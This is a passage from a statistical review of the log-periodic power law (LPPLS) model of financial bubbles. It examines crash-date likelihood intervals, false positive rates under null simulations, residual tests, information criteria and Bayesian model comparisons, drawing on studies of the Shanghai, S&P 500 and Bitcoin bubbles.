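A single matrix equation gives the best A, B, C₁ and C₂ for any choice of t_c, m and ω, so the search covers only those last three parameters. Filimonov and Sornette moved a six-month window through the Shanghai index from 1999 to 2011 and never found more than three competing low points in the fitting error. Windows that qualified as bubbles usually had only one.

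The new form makes the best fit much easier to find, but it does not narrow the range of t_c values that fit almost as well. It describes exactly the same curves as the old form, so the smallest possible squared error for any given t_c is unchanged.

Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, then estimated the uncertainty in the crash date. They started from the profile likelihood, which gives every candidate date a score. The analyst fixes t_c at one date and chooses all the other parameters to minimize the sum of squared residuals, and F(t_c) is that minimum. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of that date is proportional to F(t_c)^(−n/2), where n is the number of prices. The analyst repeats this for every date and divides each likelihood by the largest, so that the best date scores 1. The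 likelihood interval consists of all dates that score above a cutoff, here 0.05.

Their example is the Shanghai bubble of 2015, with a window of 180 calendar days ending on 12 June, the day the index peaked. The best date was 8 July, with F = 0.0597, and there was a second low point at 18 June, with F = 0.0604. The two forecasts were 20 days apart, but their squared errors differed by about 1%, and the earlier date still scored 0.64. The standard filter would have rejected the 18 June fit because its ω of 5.85 was just below the usual minimum of 6, even though 18 June was much closer to the actual peak.

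The profile likelihood treats the best-fit values of the other parameters as if they were known, although they are estimated from the same prices and have absorbed some of the noise. The modified profile likelihood multiplies each score by a correction for this. Roughly, the correction lowers a date's score if the date fits well only when the other parameters take finely tuned values. In the Shanghai example, the correction reversed the order, with 18 June scoring 1 and 8 July 0.91.

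The interval is clearly better than a single date, but it is not guaranteed to contain the right date any fixed share of the time. Filimonov and colleagues took the 5% cutoff from a suggestion by the statistician Ronald Fisher, and they explain that the usual conversion into a confidence level fails when the likelihood has several peaks. The scores are also calculated as if residuals were independent, although Sornette and colleagues accept that each day's residual carries over much of the previous one. If 120 correlated prices held only as much information as 12 independent ones, the exponent n/2 would shrink tenfold and a date with a score of 0.05 would instead score 0.74, so the method could be ruling out quite plausible dates.

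The estimated date also depends on the length of the window. As of 12 June 2015, windows of up to 160 days put the end of the Shanghai bubble at about that day. Windows of 180 to 350 days gave dates 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days later, and longer ones gave no stable date. In artificial series that followed the formula, the dates from different window lengths converged as the end approached. Filimonov and colleagues attributed the disagreement on actual prices to model error, meaning that the formula only approximates the process that generates prices. Window length mattered less for the S&P 500 in 1987, when fits to prices up to 15 April already favoured a date around October at almost every length. But Filimonov and colleagues chose all three episodes they examined knowing how each had ended.

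Interval estimates of a critical time have also spread beyond finance. Zaccagnino, Sornette and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating unrest at Campi Flegrei signals a critical transition*, fitted a related curve, without oscillations, to data from a restless volcano near Naples. The ground uplift data gave a critical time of late 2033, with a 95% interval from late 2032 to mid-2034, and the earthquake data gave mid-2031, with an interval from late 2029 to mid-2033. The two intervals overlap, but each best estimate lies outside the other's interval.

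### Precise predictions from loose parameters

Poorly determined parameters do not always spoil a forecast. If the data fix only the product of two parameters, each one can take almost any value, yet a prediction that depends only on the product is precise. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Sethna's group found a milder version of this in biology, where every model they examined had eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) explains that such models can still predict well because the parameter values that fit the data lie along directions in which the model's behaviour barely changes. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) gives diffusion as an example from physics. The spread of one substance through another depends on many molecular details,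 but it can be predicted from a single measured number, the diffusion constant.

A prediction from the fitted curve is reliable only if all the parameter values that fit the prices well lead to the same prediction. They may do so for the price a day or two after the window, but they do not for the critical time, because t_c is itself one of the parameters and changes the most along the flattest direction of the Hang Seng fit. The two curves in the earlier example pass through the same crests, but their critical times are 30 days apart.

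Demos, Zhang and Sornette (2015), in *Birth or Burst of Financial Bubbles*, found that the start of a bubble is much better constrained than its end, whatever the date of the analysis. They treated the start date as another parameter to estimate and examined the Hessian for four historical bubbles and many artificial series.

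## Would the same curve fit prices that contain no such pattern?

The artificial series in the previous section all contained the LPPLS curve, so they tested only how well a fit recovers a pattern that is there. Fitting the curve to prices without the pattern also matters, because least squares always returns values for the seven parameters, even when the formula has nothing to do with the prices, as Liberatore noted in *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010).

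### The recipe

A null model is a process without the claimed pattern, and a null simulation uses one as follows.

1. Generate many artificial price histories from the null model, each as long as the real one.
2. Fit the curve to each history and apply the final test, with the same parameter limits, search method and settings as for the real prices.
3. Count the histories in which the procedure gives a positive result. Their share is the false positive rate.

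A statistical test's nominal level is the false positive rate it should have, usually 5% or 1%. Its critical value is the threshold a result must pass to count as positive at that level, and textbooks print these values for common tests. If the printed value suits the procedure, a test at the 1% level gives a false positive in about 1% of the artificial histories. If the share is much larger, the analyst can instead use the value that only 1% of the artificial histories pass. The p-value of the real prices is then the share of artificial histories with a result at least as extreme as theirs.

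### Residuals that seem to return to the curve

Many LPPLS studies end with a test of the residuals, as a safeguard against spurious fits. If the curve describes the prices, deviations from it should die away. If the prices are a random walk and the curve merely lies near them, the deviations should wander. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test separates the two cases by estimating δ in

u_t − u_(t−1) = δu_(t−1) + terms for earlier changes + noise

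where u_t is the residual on day t. For a random walk, δ is zero. If δ is negative, deviations tend to shrink. The test statistic is the estimate of δ divided by its standard error, and the printed critical value at the 1% level is −2.57. Anything lower counts as evidence that the residuals return to the curve.

That critical value applies to an unadjusted series, but least squares has already chosen the curve that keeps the residuals small. Even if the prices are a pure random walk, the fitted curve runs through the middle of them, so the residuals cross zero repeatedly, which looks like a pull towards the curve. Statisticians have separate tables for simple adjustments, in which the 1% critical value is about −3.43 after subtracting the estimated average from a random walk and about −3.96 after subtracting a fitted straight line. The LPPLS curve also bends and oscillates, so its critical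 value should be lower still, but no standard table gives it.

Grobys tested this by simulation. He drew monthly returns at random from those of the S&P 500 between January 1871 and November 2022, allowing repeats, until he had a series of the same length, then added them up into an artificial price history. This keeps the average growth and the frequency of very good and very bad months, but the random order removes any log-periodic pattern. He made 1,000 such histories, another 1,000 from daily returns between 1980 and 1986, and another 1,000 from nine years of daily prices of gold futures, which are contracts to buy gold at a later date.

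| | S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic, real prices | −3.23 | −2.62 | −4.62 |
| Printed 1% critical value | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| False positives at the nominal 1% level | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| False positives at the nominal 5% level | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Corrected 1% critical value | −5.24 | −5.19 | −5.05 |
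| Corrected p-value, real prices | 0.596 | 0.813 | 0.058 |

All three real series show the pattern at the 1% level under the printed value, but so do more than four-fifths of the series from which Grobys had removed it. The S&P 500 results are unremarkable under the corrected values. For the monthly data, 596 of the 1,000 artificial histories gave a lower statistic than the real one. Only gold comes close to significance. Its fitted ω is exactly 5, the lowest value Grobys allowed, so the best fit probably lies at an even slower oscillation, which is hard to distinguish from a trend.

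Most of the distortion comes from fitting the curve. Grobys also ran a related test for explosive growth on the log prices without fitting a curve. At the nominal 1% level, it gave false positives in 13% of the monthly histories and 8.7% of the daily ones. With corrected thresholds, it indicated explosive growth in the real monthly prices (p = 0.037) but not in the daily prices before the 1987 crash (p = 0.392).

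### How far the resampling result reaches

Drawing returns one at a time removes both the log-periodic pattern and volatility clustering, the tendency of large price moves to follow other large moves. Grobys therefore repeated the monthly simulation with blocks of consecutive returns, 13 months long on average, which keep some of the clustering. The results hardly changed. He did not repeat the daily simulation with blocks, although clustering is stronger in daily prices.

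To check the search for the best fit, Grobys also refitted the real monthly prices from 500 random starting points, 263 of which led to a valid solution. The best squared error was only 0.1% below the median, so the starting point made little difference to the quality of the fit. But the critical time ranged from 29 months to 152 years after the end of the data.

The choice of windows is a more serious limitation. The formula describes a single bubble, while the monthly series covers 151 years and includes the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2008. The daily window runs for seven years and stops 202 trading days before the 1987 crash. A defender of the model could reasonably say that the p-values of 0.596 and 0.813 show only that the formula does not suit these windows. The false positive rates are harder to dismiss because they describe the test, not any bubble. Grobys did not measure them in windows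 of a few hundred days, but least squares keeps the residuals small there too, which is what distorts the test.

A high p-value also does not show that the pattern is absent. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a pattern that is there. Grobys acknowledges that a single test on a whole sample has little power to detect a short bubble near the end of the sample, and he did not try the corrected test on artificial series that contain the LPPLS curve. Noise may also make the curve hard to detect. Liberatore compared the slow and fast movements of prices in historical bubbles with those of simulated noise, and found enough noise to hide the curve even in the slow movements, where the curve should be easiest to see.

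### A filter with few false positives

Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009), in *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, reported a false positive rate of about 0.2%, which seems to contradict Grobys. They had changed the model so that deviations from the curve die away instead of accumulating, and they used the residual test as part of their check on this version.

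Their null model was GARCH, a standard model of returns in which volatility clusters but the direction of the next move is unpredictable. They estimated it on the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008 and generated 2,000 series, half of them 1,500 days long and half between 750 and 1,500 days. They then fitted the curve to the series and kept only fits in which the trend accelerated upward, m was between 0.1 and 0.9, ω was between 6 and 13, C was within a set limit, and t_c was at most a year ahead. Only 0.2% of the series in one half and 0.1% in the other passed.

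The low rate therefore comes from the filter and is not evidence for the residual test. In fact, the residual results of Lin and colleagues seem to agree with those of Grobys. Their table reports that the test did not reject a random walk for 94.1% of series at the 1% level and 72.8% at the 0.1% level. This cannot be right, because a stricter test rejects less often, so the second figure should be higher. The figures make sense only as percentages rejected. On that reading, about 94% of the pattern-free series had residuals that seemed to return to the curve at the 1% level, even more than Grobys found, although Lin and colleagues conclude the opposite in their text.

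The same correction weakens one of Lin and colleagues' arguments from real prices. They moved a 750-day window through the S&P 500 in steps of 25 days. All 14 windows that passed the filter also passed the residual test, which they took as strong support for the model. But if the labels are reversed here too, 96% of all 563 windows passed the residual test at the 1% level and 69% at the 0.1% level. In that case, 14 passes among heavily overlapping windows are not surprising.

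The filter gives better evidence. It accepted 2.5% of the real windows, more than ten times the share of simulated series that it accepted. The accepted windows ended in 1987, 1994, 1997, 1998 and 1999, and Lin and colleagues say they all preceded well-known crashes. However, the window ending in February 1994 precedes none of the four bubbles they name in this index, and no window passed in the run-up to the 2008 collapse. Because the windows overlap, one long rise can also produce several accepted windows. The six that ended in 1997 all began within eight months of one another.

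The two studies also applied their parameter limits at different stages. Lin and colleagues discarded fits whose parameters fell outside the accepted ranges. Grobys built his limits into the search, so every fit ended inside them or on the boundary, and all 1,000 went on to the residual test. He did not count how many would have passed Lin and colleagues' stricter filter. In his resampled daily prices, just over half the fits had ω above 6, and more than half had t_c within a year. These conditions alone would not have excluded nearly all the series, so the 0.2% rate may depend heavily on the search method and the null model.

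### What rejecting one null model shows

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette had already reported a similar rate in 2000. According to Sornette and Johansen, two of 1,000 GARCH series, each 400 weeks long, met the criteria. In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), Feigenbaum objected that each such experiment rules out only one way of generating prices. He added that crashes were much rarer in the GARCH series than in real markets, so GARCH was a poor model of the periods in question.

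Sornette and Johansen replied that science always works by rejecting one model after another, and that if the standard model cannot produce enough crashes, there is something new to explain. That is a fair defence of the method, but rejecting a model does not show what the new thing is. The GARCH model that Lin and colleagues used has a constant average growth rate, whereas real markets have had long periods of unusually fast growth. Such a period might pass the filter even if traders were not imitating each other and no critical time was approaching.

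Testing the curve on real prices avoids having to choose a null model. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette also fitted it to 50 random windows of 400 weeks from the Dow between 1910 and 1996. Eleven fits were about as close as those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. Six of the eleven also had parameters in the accepted ranges, and all six came from periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. The researchers had not known about the slow crash of 1962 beforehand, which makes the result more convincing. But those 86 years contain only 11 non-overlapping windows of 400 weeks, so many of the 50 must have shared most of their prices. Feigenbaum argued that one century cannot provide a random sample of independent windows.

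He also picked one small fall at random, a 0.84% drop in December 1985, and fitted the curve to the preceding prices. The curve accounted for 94% of the variation in log price, and on a chart it looked much like the fits before large crashes. Sornette and Johansen answered that they would never have accepted this fit, because its m was 3.53. That is correct by their own rules, but it confirms that a close fit does not distinguish a bubble from an ordinary period, so the case for the model depends on the filter.

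### Returns before the 1987 crash

If the average log price follows the LPPLS curve, the average return must follow the curve's slope, including its oscillations. Feigenbaum tested this on S&P 500 returns because they avoid most of the problem of accumulated shocks. From 1980 to September 1987, the correlation between consecutive daily log prices was 0.9994, while for daily returns it was 0.15.

Feigenbaum fitted the slope of a nine-parameter version of the curve to 1,958 daily returns, with extra terms for weekends and holidays. The full model accounted for 1.7% of the variation in returns. The coefficient of the oscillations was 4.5 standard errors from zero, which would ordinarily mean a p-value below 0.001. But he had searched for the frequency and critical time that fitted best, and the ordinary calculation does not allow for that search. He therefore generated 20 random walks with the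 same average and variance as the real returns and fitted the curve to each. One of the 20 gave a coefficient at least as many standard errors from zero, so the p-value was about 0.05.

Feigenbaum then ended the data in June 1986, 16 months before the crash. The coefficient was 3.2 standard errors from zero, but five of 20 random walks did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The fitted critical time was 19 June 1986, two weeks after the end of the window. He concluded that something in the last stretch of prices had produced the earlier result, but that it was not necessarily an oscillation.

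Sornette and Johansen called it naive to study a critical point after removing the data closest to it. They said their own forecasts used prices up to within a few months of the critical time, and they would have rejected the shortened fit because one of its additional parameters came out at 1,285 years. This is a good reason not to count June 1986 as a failed forecast, but a weaker defence of the oscillations, because in the same article they describe the pattern as developing years before a crash, and the shortened window still covered more than six years.

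Feigenbaum's own evidence is also limited. It rests on only 20 simulations, so the p-values of 0.05 and 0.25 have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. Lin and colleagues also argue that tests on daily returns are bound to be weak because the expected signal is about ten times smaller than the noise. The shortened test therefore fails to find the oscillations, but it does not show that they were absent.

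### Oscillations made from noise

Tests that look for the oscillations directly can go wrong in the same way as the residual test. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial earthquake aftershock sequences, each with 100 events and no oscillation, and searched the running totals for a regular cycle. By the standard formula, 99.4% of the sequences contained a cycle significant at the 1% level. The formula assumes independent noise, but each running total includes all the earlier ones. Requiring more oscillations makes false detections less common, but noise in the simulations still produced at least 2.5 oscillations, the minimum that Gerlach and colleagues set for Bitcoin, about 10% of the time.

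Sornette and Johansen cite the same study to defend the model, because daily prices do not have the spacing that produced the effect. Grobys's resampled prices are a better test, because they have the spacing of real prices. The median ω fitted to the resampled prices was 5.9 for the monthly series and 6.0 for both daily series. These values are inside Johansen and Sornette's range for crashes and close to the 5.9 expected from a running total of noise.

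The match may not mean much, because Grobys started all these searches at ω = 6 and a search often stops at a local minimum near its start. When he fitted the real monthly prices from random starting points, the median ω was 11.3. Whatever causes the cluster, a fitted ω near 6 is not enough to identify a bubble, because prices without the pattern also produce such values.

### Simulations with a real transition

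Petrillo ran the complementary experiment, on data in which a sudden change does occur. The data came from a chaotic system of five equations, which physicists first proposed to model how a moving fluid generates a magnetic field. Near a threshold, one of the system's variables stays close to zero for long periods and then bursts upward. Petrillo defined the critical event as the start of a 15% fall and tested how well two fitting methods could date it.

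He rejected the method of subtracting an exponential trend and then looking for log-periodic oscillations in what is left. Its errors were far larger, plausibly because a curve that accelerates towards a critical time is not exponential, so subtracting an exponential trend distorts the part of the data that indicates the date. The result counts against studies that prepare prices in this way.

The other method takes the median date from many windows. Petrillo considers it validated and sees its similar accuracy in earlier and later windows as an answer to Feigenbaum. But he ended the windows at fixed fractions of the variable's peak, which a forecaster cannot know until the peak has happened. Every simulation also contained a transition, so the experiment could not measure how often the method would predict one that never comes.

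## Can information criteria separate a real pattern from an overfitted one?

An information criterion is a score that falls as a model's fit improves and rises with its number of parameters. The analyst keeps the model with the lowest score. This requires only one fit of each candidate, whereas a null simulation requires thousands of fits and a choice of null model. Comparing a curve with a straight line fitted to the same prices takes a minute, but the model chosen can depend on the criterion.

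### From likelihood to a score

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model gives to the observed data when its parameters take those values. Suppose each log price equals the curve plus independent, normally distributed noise. Least squares then finds the parameter values with the highest likelihood L. With n prices and a sum of squared residuals S,

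ln L = −(n/2)[ln(2πS/n) + 1]

Between two curves fitted to the same prices, only S differs. Replacing S₁ by a smaller S₂ lowers −2 ln L by n ln(S₁/S₂).

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a criterion, now known as AIC, that estimates predictive loss: how badly the fitted model would do, on average, on a fresh sample from the same source. With k parameters, counting the noise variance as one,

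AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

The charge of 2 per parameter corrects for optimism, which for a linear formula with p parameters is 2σ²p/n per point. Over n points, and in units of the noise variance σ², that makes 2p. The charge is too small when n is not much larger than k, and a corrected version adds a term for short samples:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, approximates a different quantity, the marginal likelihood or evidence for a model:

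p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and the prior p(θ) describes how plausible each set of values was before anyone looked at the data. The marginal likelihood is thus the likelihood averaged over the prior. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible price histories, so its average is low unless the prior was concentrated near values that fit. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which multiplies the odds that the analyst gave the two models beforehand. In large samples, −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood is roughly

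BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The BIC approximation drops the prior, which is convenient but leaves an error that does not shrink as the sample grows. With eight or more observations, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does.

### Sixty prices

A straight line fitted to 60 log prices has three parameters (level, slope and noise variance), and the LPPLS curve has eight. If the curve cuts the sum of squared residuals by 20%, it lowers −2 ln L by 60 × ln(1/0.8) = 13.4. The curve then scores better than the line only if the penalty for its five extra parameters is less than 13.4. The scores below set the line's −2 ln L to zero.

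| Criterion | Straight line | LPPLS curve | Lower score | Cut in squared error needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 6.0 | 2.6 | curve, by 3.4 | 15% |
| AICc | 6.4 | 5.4 | curve, by 1.0 | 19% |
| BIC | 12.3 | 19.4 | line, by 7.1 | 29% |

If the line were true and the noise independent, five extra linear parameters would cut the squared error by about 9% on average. The curve cuts it by 20%, which is enough for AIC to favour the curve, though the margin almost disappears with AICc. BIC favours the line, by a difference that corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 35 to 1.

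The criteria disagree because they estimate different things, and neither estimates how well a curve will forecast. AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a new set of prices for the same 60 days. A better AIC is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast for day 61, where the variance of a flexible curve can be many times larger.

### When residuals depend on one another

All of these scores assume independent residuals. In price data, today's residual is mostly yesterday's, and a simple description of this is

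u_t = ρu_(t−1) + e_t

where u_t is the residual on day t, e_t is a new shock and ρ is between 0 and 1. The likelihood now depends on the shocks, because yesterday's residual already predicts most of today's. The variance of the shocks is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the residuals.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 around the straight line in the 60-point example and 0.75 around the LPPLS curve. The lower value is plausible because the curve follows some of the slow swings that make neighbouring residuals alike. In units of the line's residual variance, the shock variance is then 0.36 for the line and 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.35 for the curve. The curve's variance is now only 3% lower than the line's, instead of 20%, and its improvement in −2 ln L falls from 13.4 to 1.7. Both models have ρ as one more parameter, so the difference between their AIC penalties is still 10. AIC now favours the line by 8.3, and BIC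 by 18.8.

Standard software includes this remedy, and Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) applied it to the LPPLS model in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* They estimated ρ at 0.90 to 0.98 across four Bitcoin bubbles and warn that ignoring the correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The random walk, the extreme case where ρ equals 1, shows another weakness of the criteria, which is that they rank only the models being compared. Suppose the 60 log prices came from a random walk. A straight line fitted to them typically leaves a mean squared residual of about four times the variance of one daily change. If the LPPLS curve cuts that by 20%, it beats the line by 3.4 on AIC, as before, and an analyst who compared only these two would choose the curve. But a random walk with drift, which has two parameters, has an AIC about 82 lower than the curve's.

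### Parameters that mean nothing

If the oscillation's amplitude C is zero, the curve is the same whatever the frequency ω and the phase φ. If the exponent m is also 1, the curve is a straight line, and t_c drops out too, because shifting it only changes the level A. Statisticians call this Davies's problem, after Robert Davies, who wrote about it in 1977 and 1987. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews the work that followed.

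The usual theory assumes that the likelihood curves downward in every direction from its peak. If a parameter has no effect, the likelihood is flat in that parameter's direction. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016), a guide to statistics for biophysics, explains that the derivations of both AIC and BIC rely on downward curvature and fail without it. The standard likelihood-ratio test has the same weakness. It compares the gain in 2 ln L with a chi-square table, using one degree of freedom for each extra parameter.

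Sornette and colleagues used this test, in the form called Wilks's test, to show that an extended LPPLS formula improves significantly on the seven-parameter one for the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1987. The extension adds a time scale and a shift in frequency. It reduces to the simpler formula when the time scale becomes infinite, but the frequency shift then has no effect, so the chi-square table does not apply. Wheatley and colleagues also used a likelihood ratio, to compare the LPPLS curve with the same curve without oscillations. They fitted both to the ratio of Bitcoin's market value to an estimate based on its number of users, and obtained p-values of 0.01, 0.00001, 0.02 and 0.07 for the four bubbles. These p-values are better evidence than most, because the fits allow for correlated residuals. But the standard theory fails here too, both because ω has no effect in the curve without oscillations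 and because m was at its lower limit of 0.1 in three of the four LPPLS fits.

The size of the distortion depends on how many frequencies the search covers. The table below extends the earlier example of a sine wave fitted to 240 values of pure noise. The wave adds three parameters: height, phase and frequency.

| Distinct frequencies searched | Noise removed, on average | False alarms in a nominal 5% test | AIC favours the wave | BIC favours the wave |
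|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0σ² | 4% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 4.9σ² | 11% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 119 | 10.7σ² | 91% | 99.8% | 3% |

Two frequencies correspond roughly to the usual narrow LPPLS range for ω, and six to the wide range that Gerlach and colleagues used for Bitcoin. With the narrow range, a free frequency needs about the same penalty as an ordinary parameter. With the wide range it needs a larger one, and with no limit on ω, AIC is useless.

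BIC looks safe in this table only because the noise is independent. In correlated noise, most of the variation comes from slow swings. With ρ = 0.9, fitting a wave that completes two cycles in 240 days removes about 15 times as much noise as it would if the values were independent. Even if the analyst tries only waves with two or three cycles, BIC selects a wave in roughly 80% of series that contain none.

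One remedy is to replace the parameter count with the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely the fitted values follow the noise:

df = (1/σ²) × the sum over all points of Cov(fitted value, observed value)

For a linear formula, the effective number of parameters equals the actual number. For the search over 119 frequencies it is 10.7, so the AIC penalty should be 21.4 instead of 6. For a formula like the LPPLS curve, it can be estimated by simulation. The analyst adds artificial noise to a fitted curve many times, repeats the whole search each time, and records how far the fitted values move with the noise. Wheatley and colleagues take 7 as an upper bound for the LPPLS curve. That seems reasonable when the search covers a narrow range of ω, but the effective number can exceed 7 when the range is wide. Engineers have the same difficulty when they count the sine waves in a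 noisy signal, and *Retrieving sinusoids from nonuniformly sampled data using recursive formulation* (2016) uses criteria whose penalty is a specially designed function of the number of samples.

A significance test can account for the search over frequencies by repeating that search on every series simulated under the null hypothesis, as Feigenbaum did with his 20 random walks.

### Choosing where a bubble begins

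AIC and BIC can compare models only on the same data. A likelihood is the probability of one particular set of prices, so scores for 400 days and 100 days are not on a common scale. This is a problem for the LPPLS curve, because anyone fitting it has to choose a first day, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

Researchers used to choose where to start the fit by eye. In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph report that Johansen and Sornette normally started from the lowest price since the previous crash, but moved the start forward for four of their eight Hang Seng crashes. For the 1978 crash they moved it by more than three years, from December 1974 to January 1978, which skipped a long flat stretch that was clearly not part of a bubble. Brée and Joseph could see no such reason for moving the start for the 1971 and 1994 crashes.

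Demos and Sornette (2017), in *Lagrange regularisation approach to compare nested data sets*, proposed a rule to replace this judgement. The sum of squared residuals S always falls as the window shrinks, because it has fewer terms. Dividing by n − p, where p is the number of parameters, should correct for this, but in practice the result still tends to fall as the start t₁ moves towards the end t₂. Demos and Sornette fit a straight line to that trend across all the candidate windows and subtract it:

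score(t₁) = S/(n − p) − λ(t₂ − t₁)

Here λ is the slope of the trend, and the best start date is the one with the lowest score. For the LPPLS curve, p is set to 8, counting the start date as a parameter.

They first tested the method on 20,000 artificial series whose slope doubled halfway through, at day −100. The uncorrected measure, S/(n − p), was nearly flat, between 0.134 and 0.135 for every start from day −100 to day −60, while the corrected score had a clear minimum at the true change. On an artificial LPPLS bubble that began in July of its fictitious year, the method gave a start date in May when the data stopped early, and the estimate moved closer to July as the bubble matured. With data up to July 1987, it gave a start date of March 1984 for the bubble before the 1987 crash. Lin and colleagues had put the start around the beginning of 1984 by looking for the windows in which the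 fit first passed their filter, though they used the same index and much the same formula.

The rule improves on choosing by eye, since two analysts with the same data and the same set of windows will get the same date, but it does not show that a bubble exists. Subtracting a straight line from almost any wavy series leaves a lowest point somewhere, so prices without a bubble would also get a start date. A random walk would also produce the trend, because its mean squared distance from a fitted line grows in proportion to the length of the window. Demos and Sornette tested the method on artificial series that all contained a change. They support the real dates by their match with dates one would choose by eye, which is a weak check because the method is meant to replace that judgment.

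Wheatley and colleagues instead fit a smooth trend to a broad stretch of prices, estimate the correlated noise around it, and simulate how large the residual error should be in windows of each length. They choose the longest window in which the LPPLS error is small enough to be noise. Another option is to model the whole series as a random walk up to the start date and an LPPLS curve after it. Every candidate then covers the same prices, so the likelihoods are comparable. But a start date is a change-point, and *Single Molecule Data Analysis* lists change-points among the cases where the curvature of the likelihood vanishes, so the date needs a larger penalty than an ordinary parameter.

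### Two verdicts on 1987

Computing the full marginal likelihood avoids both BIC's approximation and Davies's problem, because averaging over the prior does not rely on the likelihood's curvature. In *A Bayesian analysis of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Chang and Feigenbaum (2006) did this for the S&P 500 before the October 1987 crash. The detailed figures are in their 2004 working paper of the same title.

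They modelled the change in log price from each day to the next, from January 1983 to 16 October 1987. In their LPPLS model, the expected change is the change in the curve plus a constant drift. They compared it with a random walk with drift, which is the same model without the curve. They used a diffuse set of priors, meant for an agnostic economist, and a tight set concentrated on the parameter values from a least-squares fit, meant for a believer in the model. The table gives the Bayes factors for the LPPLS model when time is measured in trading days; a value below 1 favours the random walk.

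| Priors | Daily changes only | Daily changes and the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 0.75 | 1.96 |
| Tight | 0.014 | 0.13 |

With calendar days, the tight priors gave 0.0066 for the daily changes alone. These priors came from a fit to the same prices. Using data twice in this way normally makes a model look better than it should, but here it made the model look worse, because the parameter values that fit the prices most closely are not the ones that make the daily changes most probable.

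The right-hand column adds the probability each model assigns to a crash on 19 October and on no earlier day. In the LPPLS model, the chance of a crash per trading day can rise as t_c approaches, whereas in the random walk it stays at 1 in 9,190. This turns the result in favour of the LPPLS model, but only by a factor of two and only with diffuse priors, and the comparison is based on a single crash.

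The data provided almost no information about the oscillations. With diffuse priors, the prior and posterior distributions of ω, φ and the size of the oscillation were practically the same, even with nearly five years of prices. The mean of ω moved from 6.40 to 6.43.

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite verdict for January 1984 to September 1987. Their Bayes factor was about 150 in favour of the LPPLS model. They also ran Chang and Feigenbaum's version with their own program and got the same negative result, so the numerical method does not explain the difference. The explanation lies in what they assumed about ρ. In Lin and colleagues' model,

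expected change = change in the curve − (1 − ρ) × (log price − curve)

With ρ = 1 the last term vanishes, deviations from the curve never fade, and only the daily changes matter, as Chang and Feigenbaum assumed. With ρ = 0, yesterday's deviation doesn't help predict today's, as ordinary least squares on log prices assumes. Lin and colleagues allowed values in between, with a prior mean of 0.05 for 1 − ρ. At that mean, if the price is 4% above the curve, the pull towards the curve lowers the next day's expected change by 0.2 percentage points, nearly three times the index's average daily rise of about 0.07% over that period. Over a whole bubble, this pull accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in daily returns, whereas the slope of an accelerating curve typically accounts for a fraction of one percent, so the pull affects the likelihood much more.

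The verdict therefore depends on whether prices return to the curve, and there are reasons to doubt that Lin and colleagues established this. Their benchmark was a random walk, which has no tendency to return to a trend. The factor of 150 therefore measures the combined support for two claims, that prices return to some trend and that the trend accelerates. A model in which prices return equally strongly to a straight trend would have separated the claims, but they did not report that comparison. Their other evidence that prices return to the curve comes from residual tests. They report that most of their simulated GARCH series failed these tests, but more than four-fifths of Grobys's pattern-free series passed a similar one at the nominal 1% level.

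The Bayes factor also depends on the priors. If an analyst fixes them without looking at the data, a random walk will produce a Bayes factor of 150 or more at most once in 150 tries. But Lin and colleagues chose theirs knowing how the bubble ended. They centred t_c about a month after the end of the data and took the strength of the pull from fits to the same period. They also gave the random walk's drift a very wide prior, with a standard deviation of 1% a day. When Chang and Feigenbaum narrowed that prior tenfold, the log marginal likelihood of their random walk rose by 2.2. The same increase for Lin and colleagues' random walk would reduce the factor of 150 to somewhat under 20. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the true prior is unknown and call this a major difficulty of the method.

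Lin and colleagues also computed the log marginal likelihood of their model without oscillations. It was between 3,175.5 and 3,178.4, depending on the run, compared with 3,173.5 to 3,177.0 for the full LPPLS model. The midpoints differ by 1.7, which is a Bayes factor of about 5 in favour of the model without oscillations. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the stronger influence of the priors in a model with more parameters. But the marginal likelihood is supposed to penalize parameters that do not improve the fit enough. Chang and Feigenbaum, who made the opposite assumption about ρ, had also found no sign of the oscillations in the prices before the 1987 crash.

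## How can a forecast be tested when the series is short?

An analyst can hide some prices, fit the model to the rest and compare its forecasts with the hidden prices. This is a more direct check than any score computed from the fitted prices.

A single bubble provides many daily prices for testing forecasts of the next price, but only one end date, so testing forecasts of the critical time, when the bubble ends, requires many bubbles.

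### Splits, rolling origins and blocks

The simplest test is a single split of the data. An analyst with ten years of monthly prices fits the model to the first eight years, forecasts the last two and measures the errors once. The result depends on what happened in those two years, which may not have included a crash.

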